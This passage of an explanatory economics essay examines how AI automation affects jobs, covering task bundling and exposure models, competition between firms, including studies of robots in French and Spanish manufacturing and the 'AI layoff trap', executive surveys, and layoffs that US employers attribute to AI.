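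The number of tasks in a job depends partly on who lists them. Besides driving, truck drivers inspect their vehicles, deal with breakdowns and fill in paperwork. If software automated only the driving, a haulage firm could still eliminate the driver's job by giving the other duties to depot staff and roadside crews. The number of tasks seems to matter less than whether the firm can separate the remaining ones from the job.

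Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) build their model on this point in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*. In a weak bundle, AI can do one task on its own while a person does the other, so the job narrows, and it uses less labour if demand is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be separated, and AI helps the person who does both. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance gives radiology as an example of a strong bundle. Radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases as well as reading scans, and the specialty is now hiring at record levels, although the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them.

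The kind of task that AI removes also matters. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two occupations whose routine tasks computers automated. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent while their employment grew by 175 percent. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to expertise, since accounting clerks kept the harder part of their work, which fewer people can do, while inventory work became easier to enter. Other changes, such as the growth of warehousing, probably added inventory clerks too, and two occupations are too few to establish how general the pattern is. But pay and employment can move in opposite directions, so rising pay in an occupation does not mean that firms are hiring for it.

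### Exposure across the whole job or in a few tasks

A firm rarely automates one task completely and leaves the rest alone. More often, software helps a great deal with some tasks and a little with others. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, built a model for this case, in which workers divide their time among tasks and software can replace labour in each task to a different degree. Two numbers then summarise what AI does directly to an occupation:

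- average exposure, the mean improvement in the software across the job's tasks, with more weight on the important ones;
- concentration, the variance of those improvements around the mean, which is zero when AI affects every task equally.

Leaving out effects that reach the whole economy, the result is roughly:

**change in the occupation's employment ≈ −A × average exposure + B × concentration + effect of the firm's growth**

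A is positive if software replaces people within a task more easily than the firm can replace one occupation's work with another's. If the opposite were true, the firm would respond to cheaper work from an occupation by using so much more of it that average exposure would add jobs. B is larger when workers can easily shift their time from one task to another. It is positive because tasks depend on one another, so workers who spend less time on what software does can raise the value of the whole job. This is a milder form of the focus mechanism, in which AI helps with tasks instead of fully automating them.

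In a job with five equally important tasks, a basic chatbot might improve every task by 0.2 on some scale, while an expense-report program might improve one task by 1 and the others not at all. The average improvement is 0.2 in both cases. In the table below, the firm does not grow, and A and B have illustrative values of 0.3 and 0.5.

| | Average exposure | Concentration | Change in employment |
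|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that helps a little with every task | 0.2 | 0 | −6% |
| Program that does one task | 0.2 | 0.16 | +2% |

With B at 0.2, the program would cut employment by about 3 percent. In this model, concentration always reduces the loss, but employment rises only if B is large enough.

Liu et al. (2025) use the same model and contrast expense reporting with the work of telephone operators, which automation took over entirely. Imas and Shukla's consultants also fit the pattern. Hampole and colleagues calculate that business-intelligence software gives management analysts, the occupation that includes consultants, about the same average exposure as financial risk specialists. The analysts' exposure is more concentrated, so the model implies that they face a lower risk of displacement.

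Hampole and colleagues also derive the two measures from Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, in which better technology moves small tasks from people to machines one after another. In US company data up to 2023, they find that employment falls with average exposure and rises with concentration.

### Whether the bottlenecks will last

Concentration protects employment only temporarily if AI keeps improving. Suppose software takes over the same five tasks one by one, with an improvement of 1 each time. Average exposure climbs from 0.2 to 1. Concentration rises from 0.16 to 0.24 with the second task, stays there for the third, falls back to 0.16 with the fourth and reaches zero with the fifth. With A at 0.3 and B at 0.5, employment is 2 percent higher after one task, unchanged after two, 6 percent lower after three and 16 percent lower after four. The formula is an approximation for modest changes,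 so the later figures are crude, but employment in a job can rise with early automation and fall as automation continues.

The loss may also come suddenly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps. A data scientist, for example, defines a question, fetches data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps in a row, the data scientist only has to check the report. Adding another step to the chain requires no extra checking, so a firm may give AI a step that a person would do better in isolation. A slightly better model often changes nothing, because the firm's existing division of work is still the cheapest. Once quality crosses a threshold, a longer chain becomes worthwhile and the firm redraws several jobs at once.

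Demirer and colleagues tested part of this by matching lists of occupational tasks with records of how people use Anthropic's AI models. They found that the steps AI performs tend to be consecutive, and that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. A language model put each occupation's steps in order, so the ordering may contain errors. The findings support the idea of chains, but they do not show any firm crossing a threshold and cutting staff.

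*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, gives another reason for a slow start. People get better at one task by doing related ones, so a firm may let its staff keep doing work that software could do. Automating the first few tasks in a related group then adds little output, and automating the rest adds much more. A reader of Imas and Shukla's essay argued that in jobs with many linked tasks, firms may hold off until only one task is left to automate, and workers who had been growing more valuable would then lose their jobs almost overnight.

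Checking the software's work is a task for people, and may remain one. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, assume that workers must spend some of their own time instructing AI and reviewing its results. In their model, when AI's capability is within a certain range, a worker uses it for part of the job and does the rest by hand, and this arrangement is stable. But a more capable tool produces more for each hour of supervision, so the same output needs fewer supervisors.

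Strong bundles could also weaken. According to the Bendheim Center's account of work by Garicano and colleagues, workers are at risk if firms find it cheaper to split jobs up. If the cost of coordinating the separate parts falls, AI does more of the tasks and people keep only a small part of their old jobs. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) adds that a bundle can protect a senior job while the junior job that used to include the automated task disappears. A firm may therefore employ fewer people even if it keeps all its experts.

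AI can also replace people without matching them on the last task. In the five-task example, a worker who does only one task does it five times as well as at the start. Software that does that task at the original quality would need to run the whole process five times to produce as much. If the worker costs $2,100 a week and software costs $100 a task, five runs of the five-task process cost $2,500, the same as the worker plus software for the other four tasks. Below $100 a task, the firm saves money by letting the worker go, provided that customers are happy with five ordinary products in place of one excellent one. Where they are not, as in surgery, the worker's job is safer.

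The opposing view is that people stay valuable as long as some essential task remains hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti model economic growth with "weak links", so that the tasks machines do badly limit total output even as machines improve rapidly at the others.

Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo has since modelled an economy in which AI handles every task essential to growth. People may still work in that economy, but their pay depends on what it would cost to replace them with computing power, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) finds the same long-run fall in all the standard models of automation, including one by Acemoglu and Restrepo. But labour's share measures income, not employment, and a firm could keep employing people whose work had become cheap.

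The theory does not predict when these changes will happen. Most US firms report that AI has not changed their headcount, but both firms about to cross a threshold and firms whose bottlenecks will remain would report this.

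## The view that competition between firms decides

Bottleneck tasks can keep people in an occupation, but they don't determine which firm employs them. A firm that uses AI to lower its costs can take customers from its rivals, and may then need more staff even if customers buy little more from the industry as a whole. Economists who emphasise competition therefore expect an adopter's headcount to depend heavily on how many of its rivals have also adopted AI.

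### Switching firms and buying more

A single firm usually faces a much higher price elasticity than its industry does. A bakery that cuts its price alone attracts customers from other bakeries, but if every bakery cuts its price by the same amount, nobody has a reason to switch, and sales rise only if people eat more bread.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm has 5 percent of its market, and AI makes its staff 2 percent more productive. Labour is its only cost, and it passes the whole saving on to clients. Clients switch between firms with an elasticity of 4, so a firm whose price falls by 1 percent relative to the industry average sells 4 percent more relative to the industry. Total demand for bookkeeping responds less to price, with an elasticity of 0.5. To a first approximation, the effect on jobs is as follows.

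1. The firm's price falls by 2 percent. Because it has a twentieth of the market, the industry's average price falls by 0.1 percent.
2. Clients buy 0.05 percent more bookkeeping in total (0.5 × 0.1).
3. The firm is now 1.9 percent cheaper relative to the average. It gains 7.6 percent in sales from clients who switch (4 × 1.9) and 0.05 percent from the growth of the market, or 7.65 percent in all.
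4. It needs 2 percent fewer people for each set of accounts, so its jobs rise by 5.65 percent, or about 5.7 percent.
5. Its rivals are now 0.1 percent dearer relative to the average. They lose 0.4 percent of their sales to the adopter, gain 0.05 percent from the growth of the market, and cut 0.35 percent of their jobs.

If the industry employs 100,000 people, the adopter's staff grows from 5,000 to about 5,280, while its rivals together cut about 330 of their 95,000 jobs. The industry loses about 50 jobs, or 0.05 percent. If every firm adopts, all prices fall by 2 percent and no clients switch firms. Clients buy 1 percent more bookkeeping, but the same amount of work takes 2 percent less labour, so jobs fall by 1 percent.

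The same steps work for any level of adoption. Let r be the elasticity with which customers switch between rival firms, e the price elasticity of demand for the whole industry's product, m the adopters' combined share of the market and g their productivity gain in percent. Then:

**percentage change in adopters' jobs ≈ (r × (1 − m) + e × m − 1) × g**

**percentage change in other firms' jobs ≈ −(r − e) × m × g**

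**percentage change in industry jobs ≈ (e − 1) × m × g**

| Adopters' share of the market | Jobs at adopters | Jobs at other firms | Jobs in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5.7% | −0.35% | −0.05% |
| 25% | +4.25% | −1.75% | −0.25% |
| 50% | +2.5% | −3.5% | −0.5% |
| 75% | +0.75% | −5.25% | −0.75% |
| 100% | −1% | – | −1% |

The switching elasticity r does not appear in the formula for industry jobs. Switching moves jobs between firms, but the industry total depends on whether customers buy more of the product, as in Bessen's model. Adopters' gains shrink as adoption spreads, because there are fewer customers left to win from other firms. Once adopters have about 86 percent of this market, even they cut jobs.

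The gap between adopters and other firms, however, is 6 percentage points in every row where both exist. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show whether the industry lost almost no jobs or three-quarters of a percent of them. The same limitation applies to studies that compare firms using generative AI with firms that don't use it.

Job losses at rivals do not prove that the industry as a whole is losing jobs either. If the industry's elasticity were 1.5 and half the market adopted AI, the firms that did not adopt would lose 2.5 percent of their jobs while the industry gained 0.5 percent.

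The example probably overstates how much an adopter grows. A firm that keeps most of its saving as profit wins few customers, and rivals may accept lower margins to keep their clients. If the adopter passed a quarter of its saving on to customers through lower prices, its sales would rise by only 1.9 percent, and its headcount would fall slightly.

### Robots in French factories

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo measured business stealing among the 55,390 French manufacturers described in the opening section. France keeps no register of robots, so they identified which firms had bought robots from a government survey, robot suppliers' information about their clients, customs records and tax files. The 598 buyers were 1 percent of the firms but employed about 20 percent of the workers.

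Between 2010 and 2015, value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) rose by about 20 percent more at firms that bought robots than at others in the same industry and area. Their employment gain was 10.9 percent measured in hours worked and 7.8 percent measured in number of workers. Workers' share of value added fell by 4.3 percentage points. Among exporters, robot buyers' prices fell by 1 to 6 percent relative to other firms', depending on how much weight large firms received. The smallest of these price falls could be due to chance, but the pattern fits firms cutting prices to win customers.

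To see what happened to rivals, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the share of each firm's market held by firms that bought robots. They compared firms with the same main industry but different secondary products. For example, two firms may both make mostly plastic packaging, but one also sells car parts, an industry with many robots, and the other also sells furniture, an industry with few. Hours worked at a firm fell by 2.5 percent for each 10 percentage points of extra adoption among its competitors. This comparison could mislead if the product lines with many robots were doing badly for other reasons.

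They then added the two effects together, giving large firms more weight:

- Robot buyers' hours grew by 3.5 percent more than other firms'. With a fifth of all hours, they added about 0.7 percent to employment.
- The average firm faced adoption of about 15.6 percent among its competitors, which reduced employment by about 3.9 percent.

Together, these changes amount to a 3.2 percent fall in industry employment. Employment at firms that bought robots rose 3.5 percent by this measure, though the gain could be due to chance. The 10.9 percent figure is higher because it counts a workshop of 20 people as much as a car maker.

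Estimates of the industry's loss vary a good deal. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared firms within broader industry groups, the estimated loss fell to 1.2 percent. They also compared 240 industries rather than individual firms. An extra 20 percentage points of adoption went with a fall in employment of 1.4 to 2.6 percent, though both figures could be due to chance.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the headcount identity suggests that 3.2 percent is on the high side. Robot buyers' sales per hour rose by 6.6 percent relative to other firms, and their export prices fell by up to 5.7 percent, so their output per hour rose by perhaps 12 percent. Since they had a fifth of the industry's hours, its output per hour would rise by about 2.5 percent. Robots could reduce the industry's jobs by more than 2.5 percent only if its output fell, or if customers moved to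 firms that already needed less labour.

Acemoglu and colleagues also worked out when an adopter grows while its industry shrinks. In their model, robots take over tasks that people did, and the outcome depends on how much cheaper the robot is than the worker. Suppose people do 60 percent of the work and the switching elasticity is 4. The adopter then adds jobs relative to its rivals only if the robot is at least 43 percent cheaper. If suppliers provide 1 percent more robots for each 1 percent rise in the price of robots, total employment rises only if the robot is at least 57 percent cheaper. Between the two thresholds, the adopter gains staff relative to its rivals but the industry loses jobs. So-so automation, which barely lowers costs, falls below both thresholds, so the adopter also loses jobs relative to its rivals.

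Acemoglu says in MIT News' *Robots help some firms, even while workers across industries struggle* that firms that adopted robots hired "only because they're expanding at the expense of their competitors".

### Spanish firms that stayed without robots

Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020), in *Robots and Firms*, found a similar split in Spain. They used an annual survey of about 1,900 manufacturers from 1990 to 2016, which asked every four years whether a firm used robots. Among almost 100 firms that they could follow throughout, those that adopted robots by 1998 had increased their staff by more than 50 percent by 2016, while those that never adopted had cut theirs by more than 20 percent.

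Much of that difference may not come from robots, since adopters were already larger and more productive before they bought any. Koch and colleagues therefore compared each firm with itself over time, and in some estimates gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters. Within four years of adoption, output was 20 to 25 percent higher and employment about 10 percent higher than at comparable firms. Labour costs as a share of the value of output fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Adopters also increased their low-skilled staff, and Koch and colleagues found no reliable evidence that adoption led to collective dismissals.

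The job losses appeared at firms without robots. The estimates imply that these firms lose about 10 percent of their jobs when robot users' share of their industry's sales rises from zero to one half. Their output falls by slightly more, and weak evidence suggests that more of them close.

The comparison has a weakness, because robot users' share of sales also rises when those firms do well for other reasons, such as a popular new product. Koch and colleagues therefore repeated the test using the number of robots installed in each industry instead. Robot users still pulled ahead of other firms as robots spread, but the loss at firms without robots shrank enough that it could be due to chance.

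They did not calculate a total for each industry. The 10 percent gain at adopters is relative to other firms in the same industry, some of which were shrinking. If firms without robots did lose 10 percent of their jobs, adopters' headcount may have barely grown in absolute terms, and the industry as a whole would have lost jobs. This reading is rough because the two estimates come from different calculations. It fits the table above, in which adopters' own gains shrink as adoption spreads while their lead over other firms persists.

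### When the rivals are abroad

An industry can also take customers from the same industry in another country. The formula for adopters' jobs covers this case if m is the combined market share of one country's firms. Suppose French firms have 60 percent of a market, all of them become 2 percent more productive, and the elasticities are 4 and 0.5 as before. French jobs then rise by 1.8 percent, foreign firms' jobs fall by 4.2 percent, and total jobs fall by 0.6 percent. If French firms have 95 percent of the market, they have few customers left to win from foreign firms, and French jobs fall by about 0.65 percent.

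In *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (2020), Aghion, Antonin and colleagues found evidence of this kind in French manufacturing between 1995 and 2017. They studied industrial machinery in general, not only robots. A firm may buy machines because its sales are already growing, so they looked for cases in which machines became better value for reasons outside France.

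French firms tend to buy from the same foreign machine suppliers for years. If a German supplier's sales of one type of machine surge in the rest of the European Union and Switzerland, its machines have probably become better or cheaper, and French firms that already bought from it can benefit more than firms that bought elsewhere. Aghion and colleagues compared the two groups and found that firms' earlier growth did not predict which of them would benefit.

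A 1 percent increase in a firm's stock of machinery raised its employment and its sales by about 0.37 percent each. Employment at its French competitors fell slightly, which is direct evidence of business stealing. But when Aghion and colleagues applied the same method to whole industries, 1 percent more machinery raised employment by about 0.93 percent. Part of that increase came from new firms, and employment at firms that existed throughout rose by about 0.55 percent.

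These results seem to contradict the robot study, which found that French industries lost jobs. Aghion and colleagues attribute the industry gains to foreign competition. They divided industries by the share of French customers' purchases that was imported. Where that share was above the median, 1 percent more machinery was associated with 0.40 percent more industry employment. Below the median, the figure was 0.17 percent and could be due to chance. For individual firms, the gain was about the same in both groups, as we would expect if the explanation is right, because a firm can win customers from both domestic and foreign rivals.

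The size of the price changes also fits this view. Across industries, 1 percent more machinery went with prices about 0.18 percent lower and sales revenue about 0.93 percent higher. For a price cut that small to raise revenue that much, the elasticity of demand must be about 6, meaning that a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity sold by about 6 percent. Other economists have estimated elasticities of roughly 4 to 7.5 between versions of the same product from different countries. The elasticity between different industries' products is closer to 1, which is too low to explain the rise in sales.

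The split by imports is weaker evidence than the study's main result. It uses simple correlations between 1996 and 2017 rather than the method based on foreign suppliers, so it may reflect growing industries buying more machinery. The difference between 0.40 and 0.17 could be due to chance. The figure for sheltered industries is still positive, whereas the worked example predicts job losses there.

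Differences in the machines studied probably explain part of the disagreement with Acemoglu and colleagues. Much industrial machinery replaces older machinery, so it lowers costs without taking over many tasks from people. Robots are more likely to displace workers directly. Aghion and colleagues reply that workers' share of value added fell at the firms they studied, which they take as a sign of automation, though the fall was only weakly significant.

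The two studies also cover different years. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated industry losses using only firms active throughout 2010 to 2015, which left out jobs at new firms.

Foreign competition may also explain why results differ between countries. MIT News reports that, in separate research on the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs nationally. Aghion and colleagues point out that American firms sell mostly in a large home market, so the customers one firm wins usually come from another American firm. A follow-up paper, *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023), reports that French areas with more investment in modern machinery gained jobs and higher wages.

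If proponents of this view are right, a country that discourages its firms from automating may lose jobs to countries that do not. But their estimates count only French jobs. Foreign workers may have lost at least as many jobs as French workers gained, so the results cannot show what would happen if every country automated at once.

### The layoff trap

Each firm has a reason to automate before its rivals do, because it can take their customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competition can push firms to automate more than is good even for their own profits. Workers are also customers, so when a firm lays people off, they spend less, and other firms lose most of those sales.

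Their basic model rests on these premises:

- One sector contains a number of identical firms. Each produces a fixed amount, so automation cuts costs but does not raise output.
- Automating a task saves the difference between the wage and the cost of AI, but each further task is more expensive to integrate than the last.
- Workers spend a fixed share of their income on the sector's product. Those who lose their jobs recover only part of their pay, from new work or benefits.
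- Wages do not change.
- Owners spend none of their profits on the sector's product.

Suppose a firm pays a worker $100 for a task that AI can do for $30, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay and so has $70 less. Workers spend half their income in the sector, so each automated task reduces the sector's sales by $35. If the sector has seven equal firms, the one that automates loses $5 of those sales and its six rivals lose $30 between them.

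The firm therefore gains $65 from each task, before integration costs. If integration costs $1 per task for the first percent of tasks, $2 per task for the next and so on, the firm stops at 65 percent. Seven firms that decided together would count the whole $35, gain only $35 per task, and stop at 35 percent. The table shows how the outcome changes with the number of firms.

| Firms in the sector | Share of tasks automated | Profit per original job, compared with no automation |
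|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +$6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | +$4.59 |
| 7 | 65% | +$1.63 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 |

With very many firms, competition drives automation to twice the level that is best for them as a group and wipes out the entire gain in profit. Each firm would still lose by holding back, because it would suffer from its rivals' layoffs without saving on its own wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that warnings and voluntary agreements cannot solve the problem. They propose a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose because of it. In the example with seven firms, a tax of $30 would reduce automation to 35 percent.

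An extension of the model covers AI that produces more per task than a person. Each firm then automates further to win market share, but when all firms do so, none of them gains any, as in the bottom row of the earlier table on adoption, where every firm has adopted AI.

What firms do does not always differ from what suits them jointly. If even the last task cost less than $35 to integrate, the seven firms would automate everything whether they acted alone or together. They would jointly prefer no automation at all only if AI saved less than $35 per task, which in the example means it costs more than $65 to replace a $100 worker. This extreme case therefore concerns expensive AI more than cheap AI.

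The weakest premise is that the money a firm saves leaves the sector. The $70 goes to the owners, and the $30 for AI goes to a supplier with its own staff and shareholders. If these people spent the same share of their income in the sector as workers do, layoffs would change who had the money but not how much the sector sold. The trap would disappear because there would be no lost sales for firms to ignore.

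The premise is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that workers spend much of their income in the sector. Bookkeepers, for example, spend far less than half their pay on bookkeeping. If they spent 2 percent, each automated task would reduce the sector's sales by $1.40, and competition could raise automation by at most 1.4 percentage points. The trap is large only if the sector is something like the whole economy, in which case owners and suppliers spend their money there too. The premise is more plausible for a region or country that buys its AI from abroad, because much of what its firms pay for AI goes to people elsewhere.

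Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax the premise by letting owners spend some of their profits in the sector. If owners spend half, the same share as workers in the example, the seven firms behave as though there were four, and automation falls only from 65 to 61 percent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that owners' spending reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. But this version still assumes that payments for AI and integration leave the sector, so part of the problem remains by assumption.

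A smaller version of the trap may remain, because owners tend to spend less of an extra dollar than workers do. Whether total spending then falls depends on what happens to the money owners save. It can pay for new factories or data centres, which also employ people, or it can sit idle.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competitors. They acknowledge that AI has not yet displaced enough workers for this pattern to appear. Aghion and colleagues found that French manufacturers' profits rose after the firms invested in machinery. This is evidence against a trap within a single industry, but only weak evidence about an economy-wide one, because factory workers spend most of their pay on other industries' products.

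## The view that managers' choices and investments decide

Competition gives all the firms in an industry a similar reason to automate, but they can use the staff time they save in different ways. One bookkeeping firm may use an AI tool to close its accounts with fewer clerks, while a similar firm uses it to offer clients a cash-flow forecast. Researchers who emphasise management think that customers, tasks and rivals leave executives a real choice, which depends on the firm's strategy, finances and other investments.

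Finances can decide whether a firm cuts jobs or expands. The bookkeeping firm has become 10 percent more productive but has no more accounts to close than before, so it has about nine more people than it needs. Each costs $60,000 a year. The owner can let them go and save $540,000 a year, or have them build a payroll service. Suppose the service takes a year to build and then earns $100,000 a year more than the nine people cost. By keeping them, the owner gives up $540,000 in the first year to gain $100,000 in each later year, an annual return of about 18.5 percent.

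With the same software, staff and clients, an owner who can borrow at 8 percent should build the service. If borrowing would cost 20 percent, or investors want their money back within two years, the owner should cut the nine jobs.

### What 734 executives use AI for

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 senior US financial executives in late 2025. They asked the executives how much of the change in their firm's revenue, employment and other results was due to AI. The table compares firms below and above 500 staff.

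| Executives' answers about 2026 | Smaller firms | Larger firms |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on revenue | about +1.8% | about +1.8% |
| Effect of AI on employment | +0.1% | −0.7% |
| Median AI spending | $12,500 | $300,000 |
| Median AI spending per employee | $357 | $258 |

Larger and smaller firms expect about the same extra revenue from AI, but only the larger ones expect to cut jobs, so expected sales can't explain the difference. It may come from strategy or from size. If AI saves 5 percent of clerks' time, a firm with 200 clerks can cut ten jobs, but a firm with three saves only about a seventh of one clerk's time.

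The answers imply about 500,000 fewer US jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4 percent, when weighted to represent the whole economy. The margin of error puts the loss between about 260,000 and 740,000 jobs. Finance and high-skill services such as consulting account for roughly three-quarters of the loss.

The expected mix of jobs also differs by firm size. Executives expect routine clerical workers' share of the workforce to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028, with the biggest declines at the largest firms. They expect engineers, data analysts and other skilled technical staff to gain part of that share, mostly at small firms. A clerk who loses a job at a large insurer is therefore unlikely to move into a technical job there.

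Executives also described in their own words which roles AI would replace or improve. For office and administrative work, they mentioned replacement about twice as often as improvement. They mentioned replacement 0.6 times as often as improvement for computing jobs, and 0.3 times as often for sales jobs. Executives at half of the firms wrote that AI would replace no roles.

The most direct evidence for the management view comes from firms' reasons for investing in AI. Baslandze and colleagues compared firms that rated a given reason as very or extremely important with other firms in the same broad sector.

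| Reason for investing in AI | Extra growth in revenue per employee expected for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developing or improving products | 1.2 percentage points |
| Reaching or serving customers | 1.1 points |
| Making production more efficient | 1.0 point |
| Reducing labour costs | 0.4 points (could be due to chance) |

For 2025, product development and customer service were the only aims of AI adoption associated with higher growth. Firms that stressed these aims reported more revenue without sizeable job cuts. Job losses, especially among clerical staff, were more evident at firms that stressed efficiency and lower labour costs.

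The management view predicts this pattern, but the same executive supplied both the reason and the result. Someone who already plans to cut staff will naturally rate labour costs as important, whatever led to the plan. The reasons and the sector together also account for only 13 percent of the differences in expected productivity growth.

### Why the typical firm adds little capital

Earlier technologies usually required a firm to buy equipment. Economists separate the effect of that equipment from other gains with the following formula:

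**growth of output per worker = α × growth of capital per worker + everything else**

Here α is capital's share of income, about 0.3 for most firms. The first term is called capital deepening. Baslandze and colleagues measure output by revenue, so "everything else" includes better products and higher prices as well as greater efficiency.

Increases in capital per worker explain only about 15 percent of the productivity gain that executives expect from AI. If the average gain is 1.8 percent, capital contributes about 0.3 percentage points, which corresponds to a rise in capital per worker of about 0.9 percent. Some of that rise may involve no new equipment, since a firm that cuts staff has more capital per remaining worker. During the computer boom of the 1990s, capital and efficiency contributed about equally to productivity growth.

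The difference arises because most firms rent their AI. Subscriptions, services and training make up 65 percent of AI spending at smaller firms and 54 percent at larger ones, and accountants record these as running costs. A few large technology companies buy the data centres. Renting lets a firm start using AI without raising much money or reorganising its work, which may be one reason adoption has spread faster than any visible effect on jobs.

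### European firms and their American counterparts

A survey of executives' opinions can't establish what AI caused. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) tries to do so using financial records and survey answers from more than 12,000 non-financial firms, nearly all in the European Union. Thriving firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so the paper takes three steps to account for this.

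1. For each EU firm, they found US firms of the same size and sector with similar levels of innovation, investment, management practice and outside finance.
2. They calculated what share of those US firms used AI.
3. They used that share, instead of the EU firm's own decision, to estimate the effect of adoption.

Suppose 40 percent of the American firms that resemble one Polish furniture maker use AI, compared with 20 percent of those that resemble another. The first Polish firm is then more likely to adopt AI. A good year in Poland cannot have raised the American figure, so any difference between the two Polish firms' results is less likely to reflect luck.

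By this method, AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent and did not reduce employment. The headcount identity then implies that adopters produced about 4 percent more with the same number of people. Their workers also earned higher wages.

Some of the 4 percent productivity gain could come from good management rather than AI. Aldasoro and colleagues matched EU firms with US peers partly by management and investment, so well-run EU firms were matched with well-run US ones. Good management may raise productivity with or without AI. The study controlled for country, sector, year and financial measures, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

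Medium and large firms gained the most productivity from AI, and gains were also larger at firms that made other investments alongside it. According to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, a news summary of the research, an extra percentage point of spending on staff training increased AI's effect on productivity by 5.9 percent, and an extra point on software and data increased it by 2.4 percent. These figures measure productivity, so they don't show that training protects jobs.

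Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the productivity gain to capital deepening, which seems to contradict what the American executives reported. This is probably partly because the surveys count different things. The European survey includes big data analytics along with AI, and firms may need more equipment and software of their own for that than for a chatbot subscription. Aldasoro and colleagues also infer the role of capital partly from the absence of job losses, whereas Baslandze and colleagues asked executives directly how AI had changed their firms' assets.

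### What most firms have done so far

Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of firms in the four countries used AI, but more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment over the previous three years and 89 percent reported no effect on productivity. The executives surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Executives in information, communications and administrative support expect unusually large productivity gains over the next three years, while those in hotels, restaurants, wholesale and retail expect unusually large job losses. So the size of the expected gain does not by itself determine how many jobs a firm plans to cut. Managers' choices could explain the mismatch, but so could inelastic demand for groceries.

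The US executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues instead expected the largest job losses in finance and high-skill services. The two surveys cover different countries and periods, but their disagreement is a reason not to rely on either for a particular industry.

Firms gave the Census Bureau similar answers in the winter of 2025–26. Two years earlier, 2.8 percent of firms had reported a rise in employment and 2.6 percent a fall. Both shares then fell by about half a percentage point, although many more firms used AI. The answers barely varied with firm size, in contrast to large firms' forecasts, so large firms may not yet have made their cuts.

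Tabarrok reports that in the same survey, 64 percent of adopters had changed nothing about the business to use AI, 15 percent had trained existing staff and 15 percent had built new ways of working. Just over 1 percent had hired anyone with AI skills. If complementary investments decide whether firms expand output or cut jobs, most adopters have not yet made the investments that would show which they will do.

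About a tenth of firms that have adopted AI say it now does a task an employee used to do. Few of these firms say that it has replaced people in many tasks, but their share grew from 2.4 percent in the earlier round of the survey to 7.1 percent in the later one.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Company announcements give a more dramatic impression. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28 percent of the total. The October figure was 1,265, so a few large announcements can dominate a month's total.

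From January to November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 total is less than a third of the roughly 500,000 jobs that the American executives expected AI to remove that year. If they were right, most of the reduction would have to come from vacancies that firms leave unfilled and from cuts too small to announce.

Three companies show how differently employers use the explanation:

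- **Salesforce**, a business software company, made 4,000 layoffs that its chief executive confirmed in September 2025, explaining that with AI "I need less heads". Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the case.
- **Procter & Gamble**, which makes household goods, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI among its reasons.
- **Allstate**, an insurer, cited AI as one factor in its reductions.

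Employers may have other reasons, such as weak sales, that they prefer not to stress. Market and economic conditions were the most common reason for job cuts in November, accounting for 25,107 of them. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers across the economy shed 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. But one poor month is unlikely to explain why Procter & Gamble set a target for 2030, and slow growth in demand for detergent and nappies would be a better explanation.

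High interest rates could also lead to job cuts, as in the bookkeeping example, by making it expensive to keep staff for a future product. Inflation rose to 3.8 percent in October (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026), which makes borrowing costs less likely to fall. One cannot tell from layoff announcements how much borrowing costs contributed.

However, neither weak sales nor expensive credit easily explains the rise in cuts attributed to AI, because both should increase layoffs of every kind. Cuts for all other reasons fell from about 1.12 million in the first eleven months of 2025 to 550,000 in the same period of 2026, based on the totals in Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. About half of that fall came from government, which had made unusually large cuts in 2025, but other employers also announced fewer.

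The remaining possibilities are that AI is replacing more people or that employers now describe ordinary cuts differently. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) describes "AI washing", in which executives attribute layoffs to AI because investors like to hear it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has acknowledged that technology executives often do this. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, says in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that the data do not show AI replacing workers on a large scale.

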